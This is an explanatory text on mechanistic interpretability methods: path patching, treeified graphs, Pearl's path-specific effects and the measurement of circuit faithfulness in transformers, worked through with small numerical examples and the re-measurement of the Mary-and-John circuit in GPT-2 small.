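A compiled transformer's weights are translated from a program rather than learned in training, so its true mechanism is known. Miller and colleagues studied one called X-Proportion. At each position in a string, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". It has two layers with one attention head each, but it uses only the first layer's MLP and the second layer's attention head, which is called 1.0.

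The network uses the direct edge from the input to head 1.0 only for token positions, which are the same for every string. Resampling therefore leaves both the position information and the output unchanged, so the edge doesn't count as part of the circuit. Replacing the edge's value with zeros removes the position information and changes the output, so under that method the edge is included.

This affected how researchers judged automatic search methods. Arthur Conmy and colleagues had tested three resampling-based algorithms on the network, but judged them against the circuit required under zero ablation, which none of them fully recovered. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the algorithms to work on edges, as the third already did, and found that all three perfectly recovered the circuit required under resampling.

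Miller and colleagues argue that the best circuit for a set of prompts is undefined until the researcher also specifies the replacement and the measure of error. This partly accepts the objection that there is no true circuit, only whatever a chosen method produces. In X-Proportion, the researcher has to decide whether working out positions is part of the task. In the Mary-and-John task, the researcher has to decide whether to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all. Miller and colleagues recommend using zeros as the replacement if that mechanism is included and means if it is not.

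But the two circuits for X-Proportion don't contradict each other. Both follow from the same program, and someone who knew it could predict which edges each replacement would require. Each circuit describes the part of the network's computation that a particular comparison reveals. The recommendation to use zeros is less convincing for a trained network, because so much of the damage from zeroing is spoofing. A natural prompt where the next word isn't a name would also reveal the mechanism for producing a name, and would keep the activations closer to normal.

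Two circuits can also have different edges but the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu et al., 2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models on a copying task in which the model sees "A B C D ... A B C" and has to predict "D". The inputs differed only in how common their tokens were in the models' training data. The circuits' edges differed between frequency ranges, but also between repeated runs with equally common tokens. Yet circuits from one frequency range generally worked on the others, and in all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Different edges therefore don't show that the network computes the behaviour in two ways. To find out, the researcher has to test each circuit on the other's inputs.

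The replacement also affects which search method appears best. In the *MIB* benchmark, Mueller and colleagues ran the same fast search algorithm on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, using edited prompts, means and the best constants as replacements. The resulting circuits were at distances of 0.03, 0.29 and 0.30 respectively from the full model, where 0 is a perfect match. But the benchmark also used edited prompts to measure the distance, which favours circuits found in the same way. According to *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), gradient-based methods that do well when the replacement values come from another input do much worse when the values are zeros.

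### Narrow pairs for exploring, wide pairs for confirming

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend different input pairs at different stages of a project. During exploration, the two inputs should differ as little as possible, so that an effect shows what a component responds to. Denoising often finds too few components, because restoring one is rarely enough, while noising often finds too many. Narrow edits also correct these tendencies. Each edit traces only one kind of difference, so researchers benefit from trying several, such as changing which name appears and then where it appears. Zhang and Nanda recommend using natural prompts wherever possible and adding noise only when no replacement has matching tokens.

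To confirm a hypothesis, the researcher should vary everything the proposed mechanism is supposed to handle. For the Mary-and-John task, this means changing all the names and whether any of them is repeated, then feeding the new prompts to every path that is unimportant under the hypothesis. If the answer comes first in both prompts of every pair, a hypothesis that omits the paths carrying the answer's position could still get a perfect score, because those paths would carry the same information on both prompts. Pairs that also move the answer would reveal the omission.

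## Running the patch along paths

Feeding different inputs to different paths is awkward because paths share parts. In the two-layer network above, where f0(x) = 2x and f1(a) = a², the paths x → f0 → output and x → f0 → f1 → output both begin with f0, so running f0 on x_c changes both. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues copy the shared parts until every path has its own copy of the input. They call this treeifying, because the new graph branches like a tree from the output back to the copies of the input.

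### Giving every path its own input

To treeify a graph, a program repeatedly finds a node whose output goes to more than one place. It makes a separate copy of that node, and of everything that feeds into it, for each of those places. It stops when every node's output goes to exactly one place.

In the example, the stream after the first layer, A(x) = f0(x) + x, goes both into f1 and straight to the output. Copying A gives two versions, each with its own f0 and its own x. Within each version, x still goes to both f0 and the sum, so the program copies x too. This gives four copies of x, one for each path. Copying x first would give the same tree.

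The algebraic equivalent is to write out the network's formula in full and give each occurrence of x its own label:

G_T(x0, x1, x2, x3) = f1(f0(x3) + x2) + f0(x1) + x0

Here x0 belongs to the direct path, x1 to x → f0 → output, x2 to x → f1 → output, and x3 to x → f0 → f1 → output. All copies of a layer have the same weights, so G_T(x, x, x, x) = G(x), and treeifying alone doesn't change what the network computes.

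Given a set P of important paths, the output of the patched run, G_H(x_r, x_c), is the value of G_T when every label whose path is in P is set to x_r and every other label is set to x_c.

### A calculation with one pair of inputs

Suppose a researcher has found that both layers matter, but suspects that f1 doesn't use f0's output. In a transformer, this could happen if f1 is an attention layer that reads from a different subspace of the residual stream than the one f0 writes to. Under this hypothesis, x → f0 → f1 → output is the only unimportant path. With x_r = 1 and x_c = 2, the patched run gives

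G_H(1, 2) = f1(f0(2) + 1) + f0(1) + 1 = 25 + 2 + 1 = 28.

The original output is 12, so the hypothesis is wrong for this pair. The table shows what happens when other paths receive x_c.

| Paths that receive x_c = 2 | Calculation | Output | Change from 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | f1(2 + 1) + 2 + 1 | 12 | 0 |
| x → output | f1(2 + 1) + 2 + 2 | 13 | 1 |
| x → f0 → output | f1(2 + 1) + 4 + 1 | 14 | 2 |
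| x → f1 → output | f1(2 + 2) + 2 + 1 | 19 | 7 |
| x → f0 → f1 → output | f1(4 + 1) + 2 + 1 | 28 | 16 |
| Both paths through f1 | f1(4 + 2) + 2 + 1 | 39 | 27 |
| All four | f1(4 + 2) + 4 + 2 | 42 | 30 |

Changing both paths through f1 is the same as patching f1 as a component, since either way f1's output is replaced with its value on x_c. The component patch gives only the combined change of 27. The path patches show that more of that change comes through f0 than directly from the input.

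The changes for the two single paths add up to 23, which is 4 less than the combined change. The missing 4 comes from the squaring. One path adds 2 to f1's input and the other adds 1, and squaring the sum produces the extra product 2 · 2 · 1 = 4, which appears only if both paths change. A researcher therefore can't work out the effect of a set of paths by testing them one at a time and adding up the results, unless the network is linear over the range in question. (How large such interaction effects are in real models is a separate matter, discussed later.)

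One way to make the parts add up is to switch the paths to x_c one at a time and leave each one switched. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026), a paper on causal inference, defines effects this way for a graph with the same four paths. In the two-layer network, switching the paths in the order of the table takes the output from 12 to 13, 15, 22 and then 42. The changes are 1, 2, 7 and 20, which add up to 30. But if the path through both layers switches before x → f1 → output, the last two changes are 16 and 11. The interaction of 4 is included in the change for whichever of these two paths switches later, so the division depends on an arbitrary choice of order.

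### Two readings of the same run

The original output minus the patched output is the part of the total effect that the important paths miss, 12 − 28 = −16. The patched output minus the fully counterfactual output is the part they carry, 28 − 42 = −14. The two parts add up to the total effect of −30 because the patched output cancels out.

The same run is therefore both a noising and a denoising experiment. We can describe it as a reference run with counterfactual values on the unimportant paths, or as a counterfactual run with reference values restored on the important paths. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use the first description.

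Swapping the roles of the two sets of paths requires a separate run, in which only x → f0 → f1 → output receives x_r and the rest receive x_c. The output is then f1(2 + 2) + 4 + 2 = 22. Restoring this path lowers the output from 42 to 22, a change of 20, whereas noising it changed the output by 16. The difference of 4 is again the interaction. The effect of this path therefore depends on which input the other paths receive.

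The two readings add up only for signed differences between numbers. Absolute differences can fail to add up if the patched output overshoots. For instance, if the patched output were 50, its distances to 12 and 42 would be 38 and 8, which sum to 46 instead of 30.

KL divergence generally doesn't add up either. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, and the first has a probability of 90% on x_r, 50% in the patched run and 10% on x_c. The KL divergence from the original prediction to the patched one is 0.37, and the divergence from the patched prediction to the fully counterfactual one is 0.51. The divergence from the original prediction to the fully counterfactual one is 1.76, twice the sum of the other two. With such a measure, a researcher can't work out how much of the effect a hypothesis's paths carry by subtracting what the hypothesis misses from the total.

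### Path-specific effects

Statisticians defined this kind of experiment before anyone applied it to neural networks. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013), first presented in 2001, considers a drug company that wants to remove the headaches its drug causes and needs to know whether the drug would still work. The company wants to remove the route from the drug to headaches. Holding headaches at zero for everyone would not answer its question, because patients also get headaches for other reasons.

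Pearl therefore defines effects by switching paths on or off, without fixing any variable at a chosen value. The cause has a baseline value, x*, and a new value, x. The selected paths carry x while all others carry x*. The path-specific effect is the outcome under this arrangement minus the outcome when every path carries x*.

This can be confusing when we apply it to path patching, because the paths that Pearl selects are the ones that *change*. If the baseline is x_r, the selected paths are the ones that the hypothesis calls unimportant. The other reading of the run reverses all the roles:

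| Question | Baseline | New value | Selected paths | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What do the important paths miss? | x_r = 1 | x_c = 2 | Unimportant | 28 − 12 = 16 |
| What do the important paths carry? | x_c = 2 | x_r = 1 | Important | 28 − 42 = −14 |

Pearl subtracts the baseline from the new outcome, so the first effect has the opposite sign from the one above. Strictly speaking, the path-specific effect is G_H(x_r, x_c) − G(x_r). Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write that it is exactly equal to G_H(x_r, x_c), which is only the first term of that difference.

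Pearl also proves a version of the sum above in which the total effect of moving from x* to x equals the indirect effect of that move minus the direct effect of the reverse move. In the table, the total effect of moving from 1 to 2 is 16 − (−14) = 30. In a linear system, reversing a move only changes the sign of its effect, which gives the familiar rule that direct and indirect effects add up to the total.

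Path patching is slightly more general than Pearl's definition. Pearl selects paths by listing edges, and each function in the modified model runs once, on new values from the listed edges and baseline values from the rest. In the three-layer example above, f1 has to run on two different mixtures of these values, which the definition doesn't allow but a treeified graph does.

### The recanting witness

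Pearl left open which path-specific effects researchers can estimate from data. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) answered this question, using the AIDS drug AZT as an example. In the paper's model, AZT can cause pneumonia, which patients treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which they treat with painkillers. Headaches affect survival only through the painkillers, while AZT, pneumonia, antibiotics and painkillers each affect it directly.

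Suppose researchers want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without AZT. They need to use the pneumonia each patient has on AZT for its direct effect on survival, but the pneumonia the patient would have had without AZT for its effect on antibiotic use. Pneumonia is the recanting witness here because it must reflect different treatments along the two paths.

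The theorem mentioned earlier, which Avin and colleagues proved in this paper, implies that no combination of experiments on the variables can determine the effect. Experiments can answer the corresponding question about painkillers, because headaches affect survival through only one route.

The proof uses two models that give the same results in every experiment but disagree about the individuals. Applied to pneumonia, each model has three equally common kinds of patient:

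| | First kind | Second kind | Third kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, with AZT | Healthy | Pneumonia | Pneumonia |
| Model 1, without AZT | Pneumonia | Healthy | Healthy |
| Model 2, with AZT | Pneumonia | Pneumonia | Healthy |
| Model 2, without AZT | Pneumonia | Healthy | Healthy |

In both models, two thirds of patients get pneumonia with AZT and one third get it without. A randomised trial, however large, can't distinguish the models, because it shows each patient's outcome only with the drug or only without it. No patient in the first model would get pneumonia both with and without AZT, but a third of patients in the second would. AZT's effect on survival with antibiotic use held back depends on this share.

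Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that transformers have recanting witnesses everywhere, because the residual stream provides a route around every component. In the two-layer network, f0 is a recanting witness. In the run that gave 28, f1 received f0(2) = 4 while the output received f0(1) = 2. Switching the paths in sequence also required f0 in both states, because the result of 15 came from sending f0(2) to the output while f1 still received f0(1). In a medical study, researchers generally can't estimate the corresponding quantity without stronger assumptions.

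A researcher can run a network on both inputs and store every value. As *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) explains, the network has no extra randomness, so a fixed input and a fixed intervention determine every activation and the output. The researcher can then send f0's value from one run to f1 and its value from the other run to the output. We could easily distinguish the two models in the table if we could see both rows for each patient.

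In statistics, *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) uses a smaller version of the same device, expanding the graph so that each edge leaving the treatment can carry its own value. If there is no recanting witness, every path-specific effect is then the effect of an ordinary intervention on the expanded graph. Treeifying also copies the intermediate variables, so a witness becomes two separate nodes, each of which receives a single consistent input. This is legitimate in a network because the copies are exact, but a clinical variable such as a patient's pneumonia can't be copied exactly.

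The theorem therefore doesn't limit what path patching can measure. The remaining difficulty is that a path's effect can depend on the other paths, as in the previous calculation, where the same path had an effect of 16 or 20. More data wouldn't show which number is right, because the two measure different things.

### One counterfactual input for all unimportant paths

When several paths are unimportant, G_H feeds the same x_c to all of them. A researcher could instead sample a separate counterfactual input for each path, but Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give four reasons against this. One is that the result would depend on how finely the graph divides the model, as in the earlier example of a layer split into 12 heads.

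Separate inputs also create values that the network never produces. Suppose three components all output 1 if a sentence has a plural subject and −1 if it has a singular one, and a later node takes their average. With a shared x_c, the average is 1 or −1, as it is on any real sentence. With three separate inputs, it is 1/3 or −1/3 in three quarters of runs if singular and plural are equally common. Such redundancy is common in residual networks. Dropout, which randomly sets some values to zero during training, encourages it because a network that spreads a task over several components deteriorates only gradually as it loses some of them.

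Another reason is that some paths cancel out, as in the earlier example of a layer that outputs −x and the skip connection around it. Feeding 2 to both gives 2 − 2 = 0, but feeding 2 to the skip connection and 5 to the layer gives 2 − 5 = −3, so the pair wrongly appears to matter in the test.

The last reason is that a single x_c lets a program calculate a value such as f0(x_c) once and reuse it wherever it occurs.

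Sharing x_c also makes the test less strict, because it preserves anything the unimportant paths have in common on real inputs. For example, a later component might output 1 if two paths carry the same grammatical number and 0 if they disagree. On real inputs, both paths carry information from the same sentence, so they always agree. With a shared x_c they still agree, the output stays at 1, and the hypothesis that both paths are unimportant passes. With separate inputs they would disagree about half the time. The shared input therefore tests whether the paths need to carry information from x_r in particular, but not whether they need to carry information from the same sentence as each other.

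The shared input seems the better default for most purposes, since the two paths never conflict on real inputs. But a researcher who wants to claim that each path is irrelevant regardless of the others has to vary them separately, and some failures will then come from the unnatural mixtures. Cancelling paths are also worth testing individually before leaving them out, because they may not cancel on a wider range of inputs.

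### How many paths there are, and how to avoid visiting them

In a network of L residual layers, a path can go through or around each layer, which makes 2^L paths. GPT-2 small has 24 such layers (12 attention and 12 MLP), so it has about 16.8 million paths. If we split the attention layers into heads, there are 13^12, or about 2.3 × 10^13, paths through heads alone. Including the MLP layers doubles this number 12 times, to about 9.5 × 10^16.

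Running the treeified graph literally would be wasteful. The last layer appears in it once, the layer before it twice, the one before that four times, and so on, so a model with L layers needs 2^L − 1 layer calculations. For 24 layers, that is about 16.8 million instead of 24.

Most of these copies are identical, however. If all paths into a copy receive x_r, its value is the one from the ordinary run on x_r, and likewise for x_c. Only copies that receive a mixture need a new calculation, and copies that receive the same mixture can share it. A program can therefore work backwards from the output and stop whenever it reaches a value it already has:

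```
run the network on x_r and on x_c, storing every node's value

value(node, important):
    # important = the important paths from the input to this copy
    if every path into this copy is important: return stored_r[node]
    if no path into this copy is important:    return stored_c[node]
    if (node, important) is not in the cache:
        inputs = []
        for each edge parent → node:
            part = the paths in important that arrive by this edge,
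                   with the edge itself removed
            add value(parent, part) to inputs
        cache[node, important] = node's function applied to inputs
    return cache[node, important]

G_H = value(output, P)
```

In the three-layer example, suppose the only important paths are x → f1 → output and x → f0 → f1 → f2 → output. The cache then holds two entries for f1, one for each mixture. The full tree has seven layer calculations, but only five are different: f0 on each input, f1 on each mixture, and f2 once.

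The saving is much larger for a claim about whole components. One such claim is that the choice between "Mary" and "John" reaches the output only through the three name-copying heads. Two of these heads are in layer 9 of GPT-2 small and one is in layer 10, counting from zero, so even without MLP layers there are about 160 billion important paths. But every path into the three heads is important and no other path to the output is, so the program can take the three heads' outputs from the run on x_r and everything else from the run on x_c, add them up and calculate the logits. The test takes two ordinary runs and one extra step at the end.

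For this to work, the program also has to store P as a short rule, such as "every path that ends in one of these heads". A list of 160 billion paths would be useless even if the calculation took little compute.

The amount of computation becomes a problem when a hypothesis requires many different mixtures. If P is an arbitrary collection of paths, nearly every copy of a component may need its own calculation, and the number of copies doubles with each additional layer. Miller and colleagues describe treeified evaluation as often intractable in practice for this reason, and left it out of their experiments. Their objection applies fully to arbitrary sets of paths but less to hypotheses that a person can state in a few sentences, since these usually involve large groups of paths that are all patched the same way.

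For a single unimportant path, the patched output can be calculated without a tree. *IPE* (Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) describes how Isolating Path Effects, the single-path method mentioned earlier, passes a change from node to node. For x → f0 → f1 → output, changing the input from 1 to 2 raises f0's output by 2. Adding 2 to f1's usual input of 3 raises f1's output from 9 to 25. Adding this change of 16 to the original output gives 28, as before. This takes little compute because only the nodes on the path have to run again, and everything else keeps its stored value.

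Even so, no one can test every path this way. At a thousand paths per second, testing the 2.3 × 10^13 paths through the heads of GPT-2 small would take more than 700 years for a single pair of inputs. Brunello and colleagues therefore build paths backwards from the output and extend a partial path only if its effect exceeds a threshold. They got much weaker results on Qwen-2.5, which has many more layers than GPT-2 small, and suggest that their search found too few of Qwen-2.5's edges.

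## Measuring what the hypothesis leaves unexplained

To judge a hypothesis H, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues calculate its average unexplained effect (AUE) over many pairs of inputs:

AUE(H) = E[δ(G(x_r), G_H(x_r, x_c))]

Here E stands for the average over the pairs, and δ is the dissimilarity measure. An AUE of 3 is large if replacing the whole input changes the output by 4, and small if it changes the output by 400. The average total effect, or ATE, supplies this scale. It is the average change when every path receives x_c:

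ATE = E[δ(G(x_r), G(x_c))]

Dividing one by the other gives the proportion explained:

Proportion explained = (1 − AUE / ATE) × 100%

If P contains no paths, every path receives x_c, so the AUE equals the ATE and the score is 0%. If P contains all paths, the patched run matches the original run and the score is 100%. A score near 100% shows that the paths in P are enough to produce the behaviour on these pairs, but P may not contain every path the network uses for it.

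### The calculation for two pairs

In the two-layer network, the researcher suspected that only x → f0 → f1 → output is unimportant. For the pair (1, 2), this changed the output from 12 to 28. Suppose D contains the reverse pair, (2, 1), equally often. The original output is now 42, and the patched run gives

G_H(2, 1) = f1(f0(1) + 2) + f0(2) + 2 = 16 + 4 + 2 = 22.

The errors are +16 and −20. With the absolute difference as δ, the AUE is (16 + 20) / 2 = 18. Replacing the whole input changes the output by 30 in both cases, so the ATE is 30 and the hypothesis explains 1 − 18/30 = 40%. The same two pairs give these scores for other hypotheses:

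| Unimportant paths | Errors | AUE | Proportion explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0 | 0 | 100% |
| x → output | +1, −1 | 1 | 97% |
| x → f0 → output | +2, −2 | 2 | 93% |
| x → f1 → output | +7, −11 | 9 | 70% |
| x → f0 → f1 → output | +16, −20 | 18 | 40% |
| All four | +30, −30 | 30 | 0% |

Four of these hypotheses each leave out exactly one path. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues generally prefer the hypothesis with the lowest AUE when the data and the number of paths are the same. Of these four, that is the hypothesis that leaves out x → output.

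The score can also be negative. With the pairs (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the network's original outputs are 12 and 6, so the ATE is 6. Treating x → f0 → f1 → output as unimportant gives 4 and −2, an error of 8 each time. The proportion explained is 1 − 8/6, or −33%, so on these pairs the hypothesis does worse than the claim that no path matters. This happens because f1 squares its input. Changing the sign of f1's whole input leaves its output at 9, but changing the sign of only f0's contribution, as happens here, lowers it to 1.

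### What counts as an error

Suppose a model gives the correct answer, "Mary", a probability of 60%, "John" 20% and "the" 20%. Under hypothesis A, the patched run gives 60%, 10% and 30%. Under hypothesis B, it gives 45%, 15% and 40%.

| Measure | Error under A | Error under B |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Absolute difference in loss | 0 | 0.29 |
| Absolute change in the logit difference between the names | 0.69 | 0 |
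| Change in the most likely answer | None | None |

Hypothesis A is exact if the researcher cares only about the probability of the right answer, and B is exact if they care only about the preference for one name over the other.

KL divergence is sensitive to a change in any token's probability. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues recommend it because it is never negative, so errors on different inputs can't offset each other. Heimersheim and Nanda caution that it also tracks a lot of variation that the researcher may not care about. Rounding can also make the divergence infinite, and a single infinite value makes the whole AUE infinite. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that this happened with the model Pythia-160M because the computer sometimes rounded very small probabilities to exactly zero.

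To measure the difference in loss, the researcher adds the true label and the loss function to the end of the graph. The label always belongs to x_r, even when every path receives x_c. Cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability of the true token, so paths that only move probability between wrong answers become unimportant. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues hope this leaves fewer paths to explain. For example, some excluded paths might carry rules of thumb that help on a wider range of text but make no difference on D.

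When measures disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, so each one tends to change the logit difference by a fixed amount, while its effect on a probability depends much more on the other components' contributions. With two possible answers, adding 2 to the logit difference raises the right answer's probability from 50% to 88%, but from 99% only to 99.9%. However, the logit difference can increase because the right answer's logit rose or because the wrong answer's logit fell. In a denoising experiment, the counterfactual run usually favours the wrong answer, so a patch that merely damages the model and evens out its predictions can look like a partial success. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two logits separately.

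Accuracy misses any change that leaves the top answer in place. It can also give one component among many all the credit because it happened to push the answer over the threshold. These problems matter more for finding components than for confirming a finished hypothesis. A researcher who uses accuracy must still decide which answer the patched run should match. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) compares a circuit's answer with the full model's answer instead of the true label, and reports agreement separately for prompts that the model gets right and wrong. If a circuit answers correctly on a prompt that the model gets wrong, it has failed to reproduce the model.

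The choice of measure may matter only for large interventions. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* compared a handwritten-digit classifier with a simplified version, replacing some internal values with those from another image. When each value had at most a one-in-five chance of being replaced, three measures gave statistically indistinguishable scores. When the chance was one in two, agreement was 0.674 measured by changed answers and 0.578 measured by KL divergence, a difference too large to be sampling error.

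### Letting errors cancel

The AUE takes the size of each error before averaging. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also describe a measure that averages first, the difference in expected loss:

|E[L(G_H(x_r, x_c), y_r)] − E[L(G(x), y)]|

L is the loss, y_r is the right answer for x_r, and y is the right answer for x.

Averaging signed errors over a dataset can exclude mechanisms that the researcher isn't studying. Suppose a researcher looks for where a model stores facts about animals by asking it which of two animals is bigger. The model may also favour common words, which adds, say, 0.5 to the logit of "horse" compared with "tapir". If the dataset also asks which animal is smaller, this preference favours the right answer on one prompt and the wrong answer on the other. A hypothesis that leaves out the preference has errors of −0.5 and +0.5 in the logit difference between the right and wrong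 answers. The absolute errors average 0.5, but the signed errors average zero, so the preference counts as unimportant. Including both orders of the animals similarly cancels a preference for the more recent word. With cross-entropy loss the cancellation is only approximate, because the loss is not linear in the logits.

Errors the researcher does care about can also cancel. In the two-layer network, errors of +16 and −20 average to −2, so a hypothesis that misses by 18 on average appears to miss by only 2. Averaging these outputs first would also give a perfect score to the claim that no path matters, since the total effects of +30 and −30 sum to zero. Using the loss makes this extreme case less likely, because feeding x_c to every path usually makes the prediction of y_r worse in both directions. But a hypothesis that improves some predictions and harms others can still appear better than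 it is. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that the measure Wang and colleagues used for the Mary-and-John circuit has the same weakness.

Cancellation is therefore reassuring only when the researcher has designed the dataset to produce it, using matched prompts on which a known heuristic has opposite effects. Reporting the AUE as well shows how much has cancelled.

Errors can also cancel within a single prompt. Some attention heads consistently lower the logit difference between the right answer and the wrong one. If the helpful heads add 4 to the logit difference and these heads subtract 1, the full model's logit difference is 3. A circuit with three quarters of the helpful effect and none of the opposing heads also gives 3, so the AUE is zero. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem. KL divergence penalises a circuit that outperforms the model, and it can reveal omitted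 heads if they also affect other tokens. It can't detect an omission that leaves the whole prediction unchanged.

### Choosing the denominator

A large ATE can make a poor hypothesis look good, especially when δ is the difference in loss. Suppose a classifier with two labels gives the right label a probability of 95%, and x_c lowers this to 0.01%. The loss rises from 0.05 to 9.21, so the ATE is about 9.16. Now suppose the patched run gives the right label a probability of 50%, which is no better than guessing. Its loss is 0.69 and the AUE is 0.64, so the proportion explained is 93%.

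Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest comparing with the loss from predicting every class with equal probability, or from predicting each class as often as it occurs. In this example, equal probabilities also give a loss of 0.69. Dividing the AUE by the rise from 0.05 to 0.69 puts the proportion explained at 0%, which better describes a patched run that can only guess. Equal probabilities are less useful for language models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, they give a loss of about 10.8, which could inflate the score even more than using the ATE does. Token frequencies would be a stricter comparison.

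A researcher can also compare with a hypothesis that excludes only the components under study. In an experiment on how a small transformer continues repeated text, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set 0% at the error from treating all paths through two particular heads as unimportant. This error was 0.432 on ordinary web text and 0.907 on a subset of tokens where the behaviour is helpful. One of their hypotheses had an AUE of 0.244 on the web text and 0.219 on the subset. These AUEs are nearly equal, but the proportions explained are very different, so a reader who saw only the percentages might conclude that the hypothesis has a much smaller error on the subset.

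### Rare failures and sampling error

Researchers estimate the AUE from a limited number of pairs, which may not include the ones on which the hypothesis fails. If one pair in 1,000 has an error of 100 and all others have none, the true AUE is 0.1. A random sample of 500 pairs has a 61% chance of including none of the pairs with errors, which would make the estimate zero. A sample of about 3,000 pairs has a 95% chance of including at least one. The largest error in a sample is also only a lower limit on the largest error across all pairs.

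One response is to test more of the cases that seem likely to fail, then give them less weight in the average so that it still describes the original distribution. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* provides a method for this, but the results were disappointing. A version that learned from earlier failures needed a median of 118 samples to show that a simplified digit classifier was inaccurate, compared with 88 for ordinary random sampling. To show that another was accurate, it needed 3,800 instead of 1,217. Once a researcher has found a large error, path patching attribution can help locate its source. This measure keeps the sign of the change in loss for one reference input.

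A confidence interval shows how far the estimate might be from the true average. If every score lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the average of n independent scores has at least a 95% chance of being within √(ln 40 / (2n)) of the true average. For 2,000 pairs, this is about 0.03. To get within 0.01, the researcher would need about 18,400 pairs.

This guarantee holds only if the researcher fixes the number of pairs in advance. Someone who keeps checking the result and stops when it looks good needs a wider interval. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* compares two intervals that allow repeated checking, using five Mary-and-John circuits of 3 to 13 heads in GPT-2 small. The estimated recovery was between 95.9% and 97.2% for all five. After 2,000 samples, an interval based on Hoeffding's inequality extended about 0.070 either side of the estimate, too wide to show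 that any of the circuits recovered at least 95%. An interval that accounts for how little the scores vary extended only about 0.005, and was enough to show at least 95% recovery for every circuit after 357 to 1,545 samples.

Both intervals need scores with fixed limits, so the experiment counted any recovery above 100% as 100%. This hides circuits that favour the right name more strongly than the full model does. For a measure without fixed limits, researchers often use bootstrapping, which recalculates the score on many random samples drawn with replacement from the original data. Bootstrapping the proportion explained should recalculate both the AUE and the ATE on each sample, since both are estimates.

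*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used bootstrapping to find how much a circuit's score can vary when the circuit and task stay the same. For each test set of 200 prompts, the researchers drew two resamples, compared the circuit's faithfulness on each, and repeated this 2,000 times. They then found the difference that only 5% of the comparisons exceeded. The median of this difference across the test sets was 5.6 percentage points, so a five-point gap between two scores on 200 prompts may be due to sampling alone.

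Méloux and colleagues distinguish this kind of sampling variation from sensitivity to the method, such as the choice of counterfactual inputs. A confidence interval covers only the sampling variation. Sensitivity to the method can be large, as it is for the best-known circuit in the field.

### Re-measuring the Mary-and-John circuit

Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit recovered 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference between the two names. They kept the circuit's components at the token positions where they thought each one mattered, and replaced everything else with averages over prompts containing three unrelated names. They then divided the average logit difference of this reduced model by that of the full model. A score above 100% means the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does, and a score below 0% means it favours the wrong name.

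Miller and colleagues repeated the measurement with other choices:

| Original choice | Alternative | Score under the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Replace nodes outside the circuit | Replace edges outside the circuit | Substantially higher |
| Use mean values | Use values from another prompt | Lower, but not significantly for edges |
| Distinguish token positions | Treat all positions alike | Lower |
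| Average over prompts, then divide | Divide for each prompt, then average | Substantially higher |

The score also rose with the number of prompts used to calculate the means, and it was higher for prompts in which the repeated name comes first. With edges and specified token positions, the median was well over 100%. Miller and colleagues find this concerning because that combination best matches what Wang and colleagues claimed.

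Replacing edges raised the score, which is surprising because Bayat Makou and colleagues describe the node version as the weaker test. They warn that keeping a component with all its outgoing connections also keeps connections outside the circuit, which can make the circuit look better than it is. But the recovered logit difference doesn't measure distance from the full model, since 120% is further from the full model's 100% than 87% is. Replacing a connection that favours the wrong name raises the score, and that may be what happened here.

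The order of averaging and dividing matters most when the full model's logit difference is near zero on some prompts. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Averaging first gives 1.75 / 2.05, or 85%. Dividing first gives 75% and 500%, which average 288%.

Miller and colleagues also found that scores varied widely between prompts under a single method. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores were in the tens of thousands of percent. They conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts, and they recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

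Wu and colleagues argue that the extreme scores are mostly harmless. They studied circuits in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, measuring how far the ratio of the circuit's effect to the full model's effect was from 1. Even when they found a separate circuit for each prompt, this distance was about 20 for one subject-verb agreement prompt, but low for most prompts with the same template. The distance tended to be greatest where the full model's effect was close to zero. Without the division, the gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts than on others. The extreme scores therefore come mainly from dividing by a number close to zero.

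This convincingly explains the outliers, but not why the median score should exceed 100% or depend on whether the researcher replaces nodes or edges. The proportion explained avoids tiny denominators for individual prompts because the researcher divides only once, after averaging. It also prevents overshooting on one prompt from offsetting undershooting on another. If a circuit recovers 50% of the logit difference on one prompt and 150% on another where the model's preference is equally strong, the average recovery is 100%, but the average absolute error is half the model's logit difference.

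### Scores over many circuit sizes

Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers use "faithfulness" for two different goals. Some want the components that help the model perform a task, while others want every component that affects performance, including those that harm it. The *MIB* benchmark has a separate score for each goal. Both start from the same ratio:

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

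Here m is the logit difference between the right answers for the original and counterfactual inputs. N is the full network, C is the circuit, and ∅ is the network with every component replaced. A circuit with f = 0 recovers nothing, and one with f = 1 has the same logit difference as the full network.

A search method usually ranks edges by importance, so it can produce a circuit of any size. Let C_k be its circuit containing at most a proportion k of the network's edges. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) are

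CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

A higher CPR is better, while the best CMD is 0. If f is 0.5 over half the range of sizes and 1.5 over the other half, CPR is 1, the same as for a perfect match at every size, but CMD is 0.5.

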